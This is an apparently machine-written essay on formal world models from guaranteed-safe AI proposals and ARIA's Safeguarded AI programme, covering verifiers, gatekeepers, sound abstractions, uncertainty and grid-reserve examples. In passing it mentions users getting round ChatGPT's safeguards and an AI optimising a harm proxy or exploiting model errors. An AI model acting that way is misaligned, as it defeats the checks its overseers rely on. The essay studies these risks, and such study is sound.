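# Formal world models from guaranteed-safe AI as tools for science, engineering and infrastructure planning

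## What guaranteed-safe AI requires of a world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems the kind of safety guarantee that regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear power stations. The guarantee is quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of a serious accident, and comes with evidence that an outsider can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defined the family and included several older research agendas in it.

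Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. AI companies mostly evaluate a system by putting a set of questions to it or by asking skilled people to provoke bad behaviour, which the field calls red-teaming. A test that finds no fault doesn't show that the system is safe, because a fault may lie just outside what was tested. They give the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation and whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release. They would like AI to become safer as bridges did, through better theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s, they report, collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes the proposal look a little easier than it is, because the forces on a bridge are much easier to write down than the surroundings of a general-purpose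 AI system, which the world model has to describe.

### The three components

An AI system might, for example, schedule power stations, deciding every half hour which ones run and at what output. Supply has to match demand or people lose power.

The *world model* for this system is a mathematical description of how the grid and its surroundings behave. Its state consists of the output of each station, the load on each line, the weather and customer demand. For any state and any schedule the AI might issue, the model gives what could happen next. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It might require that the probability of any customer losing power in the next 24 hours stay below one in a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society choose that figure by collective deliberation. The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes,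 with checkable evidence, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the best case the evidence is a proof. Finding one may take an enormous search, perhaps by another AI, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so nobody has to trust whatever found it.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs. It could confirm that the scheduler never orders a station to run above its rated capacity, but not that customers will have power, because that depends on how the grid responds to the orders.

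The formal definition is short. Let S be the set of states of the world, A the AI's possible actions and O its possible observations. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where Δ means "probability distributions over" and P means "sets of". Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The specification gives a value between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) with a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permissible range.

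All of this is relative to m. If the engineers left ice storms out of the grid model, the proof would still be valid, but an ice storm could bring down the lines. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a specification proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The scheduler takes 48 steps a day, so with ε at one in a thousand the formula gives about 95%. The engineers set out to keep the risk below one in a thousand, but errors in the model could now account for a risk of nearly 5%. Over a year of 17,520 steps, the guaranteed probability is practically zero, so the guarantee no longer rules out failure, though the grid may still run safely. To bring the daily risk from model error down to one in a thousand, ε would have to be about one in 48,000. That figure has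 to come from validation, which means checking the model against the world, because no proof can supply it.

The paper's practical remedy is to prove guarantees over shorter periods and monitor the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate. Engineers can't simply switch off a power grid's controller, so a simpler backup controller must be ready to bring the grid to a safe state. Such a monitor might interest a grid operator even without any proof about the AI.

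The world model should cover the effects that bear on the specification, but it need not describe everything else. Where feasible, it should err towards including too many possible behaviours (a sound over-approximation). The level of detail is a trade-off, because a coarser model can make proofs easier but predictions worse.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models into levels by how much safety each would give if it could be built. Several levels involve a probabilistic causal model, which specifies which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities, so that a user can ask what an intervention would do. The right-hand column applies each level to the power scheduler.

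| Level | World model | For the power scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code | An AI that learns from past schedules alone |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the grid's next state from past records |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People test it by checking that it gives enough credence to models humans have made | A system that proposes and weighs many grid models, which engineers compare with their own equations |
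| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-written, that human experts have fully audited | Grid equations and failure rates that power engineers have gone through in full |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A simplified network model with a proof tying it to the laws of electromagnetism |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never issues an order outside a set range, whatever the grid does |

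This ranking is by safety, not usefulness. Levels 0 and 5 contain no world model, so if the proofs never arrived, a grid planner would have nothing to use. Level 1 would still provide a simulator, possibly an excellent one, but nobody could inspect its assumptions. If explicit models are valuable even without the proofs, that value must come from levels 2 to 4.

Level 4 is the most ambitious of these, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it would take immense computation. Physics alone would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. They also place hand-built models, including epidemic simulators, at level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. No one has derived an epidemic simulator from fundamental physics, and one that epidemiologists have audited looks like a clear case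 of level 3. The same is probably true of most of the explicit models that scientists and planners use now. One system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and much weaker ones of the people around it.

Building such models by hand is slow, and for something like the world economy it may be impossible to do accurately. The paper therefore proposes having language models write them as probabilistic programs (code with random choices in it), and lists predictive accuracy among the main expected difficulties. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports on 410 first attempts by language models. Of the 135 attempts that described games, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The language models tended to add spurious structure to games, while most of them left out necessary structure in open-ended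 situations. A correct planner cannot make up for such errors, because it computes the safety quantity from the faulty model. These were first drafts on discrete, symbolic problems, so the figures do not carry over to a power grid, but they do suggest that level 3 depends mostly on the auditing.

### Learned simulators that share the name

Much of the current work on "world models" uses the term differently, for neural networks that learn from video or robot data to predict what a camera or robot will sense next. A robot can practise in an environment simulated by such a network without breaking anything. These networks are level 1 on the scale above. They can forecast well, but their forecasts come from millions of learned weights rather than a list of assumptions that an expert could dispute.

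Even specialists use the term "world model" loosely. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned world models, describes both the terminology and the architectures as heterogeneous, and warns that prediction error alone does not establish whether a model is safe to act on. Some researchers want to combine learned and explicit models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model alongside a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can use. This is still a research vision, though earlier results on learning models with measurable abstraction error give it some support. From here on, "world model" means an explicit model whose assumptions a person can read and a computer can reason about.

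### Two kinds of uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues use a "set of distributions" in the formal definition so that a world model can represent two kinds of uncertainty at once.

Bayesian uncertainty is expressed as a single probability distribution over the possibilities. For example, an engineer with years of records can justify a distribution for tomorrow's demand. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which no single distribution can be justified. Modellers often express it as a set of distributions, all of which they consider plausible.

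Suppose the grid has enough reserve to survive the loss of either of two large stations, but not both, and that each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both stations fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the schedule meets its limit of one in 1,000. But if the stations share a gas pipeline, and nobody has the records to tell how often they fail together, the probability of losing both could be anything from zero to one in 100. A Bayesian modeller would put a distribution over the unknown dependence and arrive at one figure, which might well pass. A Knightian modeller would keep the whole range, so the verifier would have to use its upper end, one in 100, and the schedule would fail.

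A world model needs both probabilities and sets of possibilities. Probability alone forces modellers to invent numbers where they have no basis for any. Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, that some spaces of possibilities also come with no probability measure, nor even a natural way to define a uniform one. Sets of possibilities alone discard good statistics. If a model records only that each station may or may not fail, then every station may fail at once, and no schedule counts as safe. A set of probability distributions keeps the statistics where they exist and leaves the rest unspecified.

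People are the hardest part of most world models. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They propose instead that the world model list possible behaviours for each person, some of them random, and that the verifier check the specification against every one. For the scheduler, the model would allow the share of electric-car owners who plug in at six o'clock to be anywhere between two limits, rather than predict it.

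That choice makes the scheduler cautious. It must hold reserves for an evening when the highest allowed number of drivers plug in together, which may almost never happen. A planner who wants to know the most likely demand in ten years also learns little from a pair of limits, although the upper one may be just what she needs to size a cable. The limits are an assumption too, and if real drivers go outside them, the guarantee no longer applies.

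Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough for safety guarantees. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Every approach to safety also rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both replies are good. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker, because it shows at most that an accurate model can exist inside an AI, and an auditor needs one that people can read.

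### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is in Britain. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, published the first call of its Safeguarded AI programme on 11 April 2024, according to its tender notice, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The budget was £59 million over four years (ARIA, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024).

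The programme's original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and let that AI operate only within agreed limits. Sceptics claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that an AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete, and that no one would use it even if it could. Dalrymple, the first programme director, set up a technical area to counter each claim. The plan included world models of levels 2 to 4. One possible application was power dispatch, where the sums at stake are large, since balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion over 2022/3.

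Dalrymple wanted applications where scientists already broadly agreed on how things work, measurement was not the main obstacle, and an existing predictor or controller could serve as a baseline. The difficulty was meant to come from the number of interacting parts. Models of such problems would therefore mostly organise what experts already know. They might still be valuable, but they are unlikely to uncover new laws of nature.

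The programme changed course in 2025 and now has two areas, which its current director, Ammann, describes in the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. Tooling covers the mathematical theory, the software, the ways people work with AI on formal models, and the social questions around their use. In Applications, teams try the tools on real problems. The work runs to the end of 2027. The Applications work now starts with cybersecurity, where ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight projects sharing £22 million. An earlier round of pilot projects dealt with physical systems.

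In the new thesis, Ammann presents scientific modelling as a further frontier, this time without a gatekeeper. The goal is to make models of climate, epidemics, ecosystems or the economy more formal, easier to audit and more compositional, meaning that modellers can build them from parts whose connection rules determine how the whole behaves. She adds that verification in these fields may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. This is a large concession, because a model can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the climate.

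### If the proofs never scale

*Proofs scale* means that safety proofs become practical for general AI systems acting in open environments, not only for narrow controllers or small programs. A proof about a general assistant that schedules power stations, negotiates with fuel suppliers and writes to the staff would count, but a proof about a scheduler that only sets the stations' output would not. If proofs never scale, engineers can still verify autopilots and small pieces of software, but developers will need other ways to argue that general AI is safe.

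There are reasons to take that outcome seriously. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) gives one cause: verification time may grow exponentially with the size of the AI model. Faster computers and better proof search could at least partly ease that problem. They could not remove the limit in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), which holds regardless of computing power because it comes from a mismatch between what a formal system can describe and the information contained in a particular case. Even so, a limit on what one formal system can certify does not make every useful AI system uncertifiable, and developers can design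 an AI with verification in mind.

Ammann is hopeful that AI agents will make proofs far easier to produce, but whether proofs will scale is still an open question. She acknowledges in her thesis that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She looks instead to learned certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are much easier to check than to find and whose existence implies that the property holds.

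If guaranteed-safe AI fails, how much remains useful depends on why it fails. If the AI is too large or too tangled for the verifier to prove anything about it, the world model is unaffected, and the grid engineers still have their audited equations. But if nobody can write an adequate model of an open environment, much of what people hoped to reuse would never have existed, except in the narrower domains where modelling does work.

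Dalrymple and colleagues say that partial successes would be useful, such as verified sensors, remote kill switches and hardware that works only in permitted places. These are all small things to prove safe, and none is a world model that others could use. This leaves open the question of a world model's *standalone value*, meaning what it would contribute to science, engineering or infrastructure planning without a safety proof about an AI system. The power company in the example already has simulators, forecasts and engineers who know where those tools go wrong. An explicit model would have to improve on these enough to justify building, auditing and updating it.

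## When a model built for proofs also serves scientists and planners

A safety proof needs a world model that includes everything the real system might do, while a scientist or planner mostly wants a model that predicts what the system will do. One model can sometimes serve both purposes, but a model can also meet either requirement without meeting the other.

### Soundness and accuracy

Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction, their exact version of a sound over-approximation, in one line. Let X be the set of real states and f the real dynamics, which turns each state into a probability distribution over next states. The modeller chooses a simpler set of states A, a relation a that lists the simplified descriptions fitting each real state, and simplified dynamics g on A. The abstraction is sound if

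f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

The composition reads from left to right, and ⪯ means roughly "lies within". On the left, the world changes and the modeller then describes the result. On the right, the modeller describes the present state and then runs the simplified model. The right-hand side must be able to produce every result that the left-hand side can.

Suppose the real state includes the output of every wind turbine in the country, while the simplified state records only the total, in bands of 500 MW. If the weather could lower the total from the 4,000–4,500 MW band to the 2,500–3,000 MW band within half an hour, a sound model must allow that drop. It may also allow drops that no real weather could cause.

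Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's forecasts match what people later observe, usually on average. A model that forecasts tomorrow's wind output as somewhere between zero and the turbines' full capacity is sound but too vague for planning. A model that is nearly right on most days but rules out a rare winter calm may have an excellent average error, yet a proof that relies on it could miss a blackout during such a calm. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, trace the problem to how engineers fit models. Minimising the average prediction error gives a good description of typical behaviour, but it gives no bound on how far the real system can stray from the predictions, which a safety proof needs.

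A model can also be precise but wrong because it omits the effect that matters. *From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (2026), an essay on hardware engineering, points out that no simulator can recover a physical effect that the modeller left out, however good its numerical methods. The essay adds that a model that fails outside its scope can still be useful within it. An engineer who knows the scope can keep using the model. A proof about an AI system can rely on this less, because the AI may take the modelled system outside the scope.

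Abbas, Hoxha and Fainekos (2014) argue in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* that a model should be judged by its distance from the real system rather than by inclusion. Distance is closer to what a scientist means by a good model. A worst-case distance would satisfy supporters of either test. If the real output never differs from the model's by more than 50 MW, adding 50 MW on either side of the model's output makes the model sound. An average distance doesn't provide that margin, because individual errors can exceed the average.

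A sound model can return a wider range than necessary even when the modeller knows everything relevant. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, so it treats the two x's as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1. Splitting the interval into ten pieces narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1 but takes ten times as much computation. A scientist who gets a very wide range from a sound model therefore has to check whether the cause is real ignorance or a crude calculation.

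### How much reserve to hold

A grid operator forecasts tomorrow's wind output and holds reserve, meaning spare generation that can start quickly, in case output is lower than forecast. Suppose the forecast errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero, but the operator can tell from the records only that the standard deviation is between 400 and 700 MW. If it is 500 MW, a reserve of 1,500 MW equals three standard deviations and is too small 0.135% of the time. If it is 700 MW, the same reserve is too small 1.6% of the time, about twelve times as often.

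The reserve she needs depends on what she is willing to assume:

| Assumption about the forecast error | Reserve that holds the risk to 0.135% |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation exactly 500 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Normal, every standard deviation from 400 to 700 MW equally likely | about 1,780 MW |
| Normal, standard deviation anywhere from 400 to 550 MW, worst case | 1,650 MW |
| Normal, standard deviation anywhere from 400 to 700 MW, worst case | 2,100 MW |
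| Any shape with mean zero and standard deviation up to 700 MW, worst case | about 19,000 MW |

A Bayesian operator who spreads her belief evenly over the range would hold about 1,780 MW, while one who treats the range as Knightian uncertainty would hold 2,100 MW. The 19,000 MW in the bottom row comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. It is the safest figure in the table, but nobody would pay to hold that much. The 2,100 MW figure is sound only if forecast errors are normally distributed, and large errors may well be more common than a normal distribution allows. Most of the reduction from 19,000 MW to 2,100 MW comes from that assumption, so an auditor should spend more time on it than on the range of standard deviations.

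The range also helps a planner decide whether to pay for a measurement campaign. If better records lowered the range's upper limit from 700 to 550 MW, the worst-case reserve would fall from 2,100 to 1,650 MW, so she knows in advance that the campaign might save 450 MW of reserve. A single standard deviation of 500 MW would make the campaign look worthless, because the model would treat that figure as certain.

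The example shows the value of stating uncertainty honestly, but advocates of formal models need a stronger conclusion. The calculations require neither a safety proof about an AI system nor a formal world model, and any statistician could do them in a spreadsheet.

Their case is stronger when parts of a system depend on one another. Suppose the region also relies on two transmission lines, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. As with the two power stations that shared a pipeline, the chance of losing both on the same day is 0.01% if the failures are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 1% if nobody knows how they depend on each other. It would be 1% if the lines always failed together, for example because the same storm took down both.

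Raising the operator's reserve from 1,500 to 2,100 MW cuts the worst-case risk of a wind shortfall from 1.6% to 0.135%. The worst-case risk from the wind and the lines together is still about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the lines, so buying more reserve would barely help. Checking the storm records might help a lot. If they show that at most one in ten failures of one line coincides with a failure of the other, the worst-case risk from the lines falls from 1% to 0.1%. The operator can easily see this with two lines, but a national grid has thousands of components that share weather, fuel, software and maintenance crews. A computer reasoning about a formal model of that grid might find dependencies that no spreadsheet would show.

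### Keeping the forecast and adding the limits

A single model can give engineers both a forecast and a set of limits. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff start with an ordinary predictive model, keep its equations unchanged, and add sets of possible disturbances and errors. An optimisation program then finds the smallest sets that account for every recorded run of the real system. Engineers can still use the central prediction as a forecast and read the physics in the equations. The sets supply the limits that a proof requires.

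Data alone can't make such a model fully sound. As *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains, a safety property carries over from a model to a system if, and only if, the model's possible outputs include all of the system's. Engineers can check that only for the samples they have. What they can get is a probability. With n recorded runs and d adjustable limits, the model will on average cover at least

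1 − d/(n + 1)

of new runs. For a simulated pendulum with five adjustable limits, a stricter version of the bound gives 95% coverage from 500 runs, with a chance of less than one in a million that the data were misleadingly kind. Reaching 98% with the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. The bounds apply only while new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so they lapse when the conditions change.

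The experiments also show that a model can be sound enough for a proof but useless as a simulator. In one version, the pendulum model only had to contain each measured output at the time it was measured. It did so for 99% of unseen runs but couldn't reproduce any of them as a continuous history, because no motion the model permitted connected the individual points. Such a model can be used to prove that the pendulum never swings past some angle, but not to replay a run. Requiring the model to reproduce whole histories fixed this and hardly enlarged its sets. When Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also required a simulated drone's model to match the drone's internal states, the sets became about two-thirds larger in each output dimension. A modeller who hopes that scientists will reuse a safety model should ask at the start which of these requirements the scientists need.

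The closest thing to a practical demonstration is a test of a car brake on a bench. For *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) recorded braking under eight combinations of temperature and surface condition, including wet and corroded discs. They fitted an ordinary model to each run, then one to six of the runs together. The joint model's mean-square error was about ten times the average of the separate fits for pressure, and about four times for torque. To keep ordinary models accurate throughout, engineers would need one for each of 96 combinations of conditions, not counting changes of hardware. When the team added uncertainty sets to the joint model, it enclosed all six runs and the two they had held back.

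This is encouraging for design work, where an engineer wants to know early whether some combination of parts might brake too weakly. It helps less with prediction, because the central forecast still comes from the joint fit, with its larger errors, and the sets only show how far off it might be. The statistical support is also weak, since six limits fitted to six runs give, by the formula above, a guaranteed average coverage of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The team acknowledges that useful guarantees would need many more tests, and the inclusion of two unseen runs adds little. When the engineers doubled a gain in the pressure controller, the old model's limits missed part of the brake's response until the team widened them with new data.

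The same paper proves more generally that sound models of separate parts combine into a sound model of the whole, even when the parts feed back into each other. For a machine with five parts and four variants of each, testing every assembled machine would mean 1,024 configurations, whereas testing the parts separately would mean 20. This is attractive to any firm whose suppliers deliver parts at different times. The drawback is that combining models makes their predictions looser. The combined brake model allowed a wider range of torques than either the friction model using measured pressures or a single model fitted to the whole brake. In a chain of many parts, the final range might be too wide to answer the planner's question.

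### Four ways for the safety aim to fail

If the search for proofs were the only part to fail, the engineers would still have their grid model. The safety aim could also fail because of problems with the specification, adoption or the model itself, and what remained would differ in each case.

Finding proofs might be too hard. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Omohundro replies that the AI can be required to write a small program or control policy, along with a proof that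 the program or policy is safe, so nobody needs to verify the large network.

Specification is a separate difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm may also stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it. A planner largely avoids these problems because she can write down what she wants to know, such as how many hours a year a line will overload. But the safety specification may still have shaped the model she inherits, because modellers include what bears on the specification and may leave out the rest. A model built to bound the risk of blackouts could lack the prices and emissions that a planner needs, and adding them later may take a lot of work.

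Adoption might also fail even if every component works. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of specifications and verification methods to be spread over many AI systems, with each system cheaper to check than the last. Without those systems, the formal models would still exist, but scientists and planners would have to pay for them on their own.

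If nobody can write an adequate model, the work would leave only a notation and some software, perhaps with a few audited models of narrow subsystems. But a model can be adequate for one use and not for another. A grid model that is wrong in one half-hour out of a thousand can guarantee almost nothing over a year, as the earlier calculation showed, yet many planners would be delighted with it. Its errors rule out both guarantees and planning only when they affect something the planner also depends on, such as the causes of blackouts.

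### Is the world too complex to model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson makes the fullest case that adequate models are out of reach. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

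Dickson also notes that engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars used a formal tool to rule out faults in the lander's software, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land. By the analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software verification would leave the other four-fifths. He adds that proofs about physical machines would be worth so much money that, if they were remotely practical, several examples would easily come to mind.

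Part of this criticism is misdirected. A commenter on the essay objected that Dalrymple and colleagues propose much narrower checks, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating bodies. Omohundro adds that a proof doesn't have to follow every movement of a system. For example, the energy of a weight on a frictionless spring stays constant, which limits how far the weight can ever travel, and a proof of this limit doesn't need to simulate the motion. But predicting where the weight will be at noon still requires calculating its motion from a good measurement of where it started. Dickson's worry about starting conditions therefore remains serious for forecasting, even where Omohundro has answered it for safety.

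Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a poor model which includes its own uncertainty yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works well for safety, because an operator who finds the guarantee too weak can refuse the AI's plan and use a simpler controller. Science has no such fallback, so a climate model that allows warming of anywhere between one and eight degrees may describe the uncertainty accurately, but a scientist still won't know how much warming to expect. Infrastructure planning lies in between. The builder of a sea wall can use an upper limit on the water level directly, although a very loose one will make the wall too expensive.

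Dalrymple and colleagues also credit world models with making assumptions explicit. Scientists value that too, but they can also gain confidence in a model by making many predictions and checking how they turn out. People can come to trust learned weather models this way, without a list of assumptions to audit. The case for explicit models is therefore strongest where feedback is scarce, as with rare disasters or decisions whose results take decades to appear.

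Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model merely moves the problem, since someone must now show that the model matches reality. This is a serious objection to a safety guarantee, and only validation can answer it. It has little force against scientific modelling, because scientists already work to find out whether their models match reality, and with an explicit model they at least know what to test.

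Scientists can also get by with less accuracy, because nothing in nature searches a model for its weak points. Omohundro says that how accurate a model must be for safety depends on the strength of the adversary, and gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Chip designers rely on a digital model in which reading one memory cell doesn't change its neighbours. That model was accurate enough for ordinary use, but attackers found that repeatedly reading certain cells flips bits nearby, and used this to steal cryptographic keys. Planners need more accuracy than scientists because power grids have real attackers, and because a computer asked for the cheapest plan that passes the model will tend to pick plans that look cheap because of the model's errors.

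Dickson concedes that asking for rough estimates of failure rates would be much more reasonable than asking for guarantees. Planners often ask only for rough estimates. His argument is therefore strong evidence against ambitious safety proofs, but much weaker evidence against the value of world models apart from those proofs.

### Consistency instead of correctness

Ammann proposes checking scientific models for consistency because the evidence comes in many forms and the causal structure is uncertain. There may then be no agreed account of the world to check a model against. Her thesis doesn't specify what a consistency check would involve, but it could take several forms. A checker could confirm that, within one model, the units match and the water leaving a reservoir equals the water entering the river below. It could compare two connected models, so that a hospital model doesn't assume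 more patients than the epidemic model produces. It could also compare a model with observations, which Ammann proposes for running systems to detect anomalies.

In the wind example, suppose one team puts the standard deviation of the forecast error between 400 and 550 MW, and another puts it between 600 and 700 MW. No value satisfies both, so a computer can report the conflict at once, though it can't tell which team is wrong. Now suppose the second team's range is 500 to 700 MW. The two ranges overlap between 500 and 550 MW, so the combined model passes every consistency check and gives a reserve of 1,650 MW. If the true value is 650 MW, the checks have missed the first team's error, and the reserve fails about 0.56% of the time, four times as often as intended.

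Proofs need a consistent model because a model whose assumptions contradict each other permits no behaviour at all. A verifier that checks whether any permitted behaviour leads to a blackout will then find none and certify the schedule as safe. Conclusions that a scientist draws from contradictory assumptions are just as unreliable. Large models with many authors are especially likely to contain contradictions, so a quick mechanical check for them would be worth having even if no one ever used the model to prove anything about an AI.

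Giving up correctness is also a smaller loss than it first appears, since engineers never had it for physical systems. They show that a model is consistent with the runs they recorded and estimate the probability that it will be consistent with the next one. But engineers can test the brake again under conditions they choose. The climate and the world economy have each had only one history, under conditions that keep changing, so the coverage formula doesn't apply to them. A consistency check on these subjects would lack the probability that makes it informative in engineering, and scientists would still have to judge how far to believe the model.

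### What the models would be worth

The standalone value of an explicit model can be written as

V = p × B − C

where p is the chance that a usable model exists, B is its benefit over the next-best tool, and C is the extra cost of rigour. C isn't multiplied by p, because the modellers have to pay it before they know whether the model will be any good. The investment is worthwhile if p is greater than C/B.

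B is the easiest of these to exaggerate. Suppose a megawatt of reserve costs £30,000 a year. The 450 MW that better records might save would be worth £13.5 million a year, but none of it counts towards B because a statistician with a spreadsheet would have found the same saving. Now suppose an explicit model tracks shared causes of failure across the whole grid and so lets the operator release another 100 MW, worth £3 million a year. If p is 50% and C is £1 million a year, V is £0.5 million. If her existing simulators could already have found half of the extra saving, B falls to £1.5 million and V becomes a loss of £0.25 million. B can even be negative if the model's upper limits are loose and people act on them by buying reserve they don't need.

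The probability p should be the chance of a usable model given that the proofs never scaled. This is lower than the initial estimate, because bad models are one reason proofs might fail to scale. The correction may be small. Suppose usable models initially had a 60% chance, and proofs would have scaled in 30% of the cases with usable models and in no others. Proofs then fail to scale in 82% of all cases. Usable models exist without scalable proofs in 42% of all cases, so p is 42/82, or about 51%. The correction is even smaller for someone who already thought the proofs unlikely to scale.

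AI systems are reducing the work of writing formal models and searching for proofs. They may do less to reduce the work of deciding whether the assumptions are true. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as verification grows, and people have to audit these carefully. A planner who wants only the model can skip the proof search but still needs that audit.

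## Modelling languages and software built so far

Before anyone can audit or reuse a world model, someone has to write it in a language a computer can process. ARIA's programme has paid for several such languages, and for software to edit, run and check models. Anyone can already try much of this software in a web browser. It can simulate fairly realistic physical systems, but most of what it can prove concerns simpler models.

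### One foundation for several kinds of model

Modellers use different languages for different kinds of change. Differential equations describe quantities that vary smoothly, such as temperature. Markov processes describe random jumps between states, and Petri nets describe events that compete for shared resources. Hybrid automata describe systems that switch between modes and vary smoothly within each one, such as a room whose thermostat turns the heating on and off. A vaccine supply chain involves all of these kinds of change. If each team models its part in its own language, someone has to translate between the models by hand, and a verifier can't trace an assumption from one part to the next.

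A single definition can cover a good deal of this, as Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, demonstrate. They start from the Moore machine, an old model of a device that takes inputs and displays outputs. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O and two functions:

v : S → O

u : S × A → S

One function gives what an observer sees in each state, and a second gives the next state after an action. Capucci and Myers let the second function return something more general than a next state.

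| Kind of model | What u returns |
|---|---|
| Deterministic machine | One next state |
| Non-deterministic machine | A set of possible next states |
| Markov process | A probability distribution over next states |
| Differential equation | A direction and speed of change |

The guaranteed-safe definition of a world model, whose function returns a set of distributions, follows the same pattern. A rule proved for the general definition, such as one about wiring two machines together, applies to every row. Hybrid automata are not among Capucci and Myers's examples, but another team in the programme handles them with an extended kind of Petri net.

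Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine, suits this work because it can describe how parts connect, whatever they contain. The designers of CatColab, one of the programme's modelling tools, give another reason in Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*. They use "frame" for the language and rules within which someone writes a model. A spreadsheet allows almost anything, so people can break its hidden assumptions without noticing. Language models make this worse because they produce material quickly and tend to do whatever is easiest. The designers want stricter frames that users can change when they become too restrictive. Category theory has precise rules for translating between frames, so the data can be carried over to the new one.

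Their example is a public dataset of American air journeys. Each flight belongs to one direction of a trip, and each direction belongs to a ticket, but the flight table also lists the ticket directly. Both ways of looking up a flight's ticket should give the same result. Once a user states this as a rule, a type checker tests every row. Language models also proposed rules, many of which fitted the data and some of which didn't. An ordinary database can enforce many such rules too, so the case for category theory depends on its making changes of frame easier. The designers support that claim with working demonstrations, but they don't compare their results with what good database engineers could do.

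### A vaccine batch as a Petri net

A Petri net has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as rectangles. Places hold tokens. A transition can fire only if every input place has enough tokens. When it fires, it removes tokens from its input places and adds tokens to its output places.

Suppose a factory has two batches of vaccine and one refrigerated van. The net needs four places: batches at the factory, batches on the road, batches at the clinic, and idle vans. "Load" removes a token from the factory and one from the idle vans, and adds one on the road. "Deliver" removes the token on the road, and adds one at the clinic and one to the idle vans. Since "Load" requires an idle van, the second batch can't leave until the van is back.

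This net has only five reachable states, so a computer can check each one and prove that two batches are never on the road at once. A shorter proof uses the fact that loading lowers the number of idle vans by one and raises the number of batches on the road by one, while delivering does the reverse, so the two numbers always add up to one. This proof needs no list of states and works just as well for a thousand batches.

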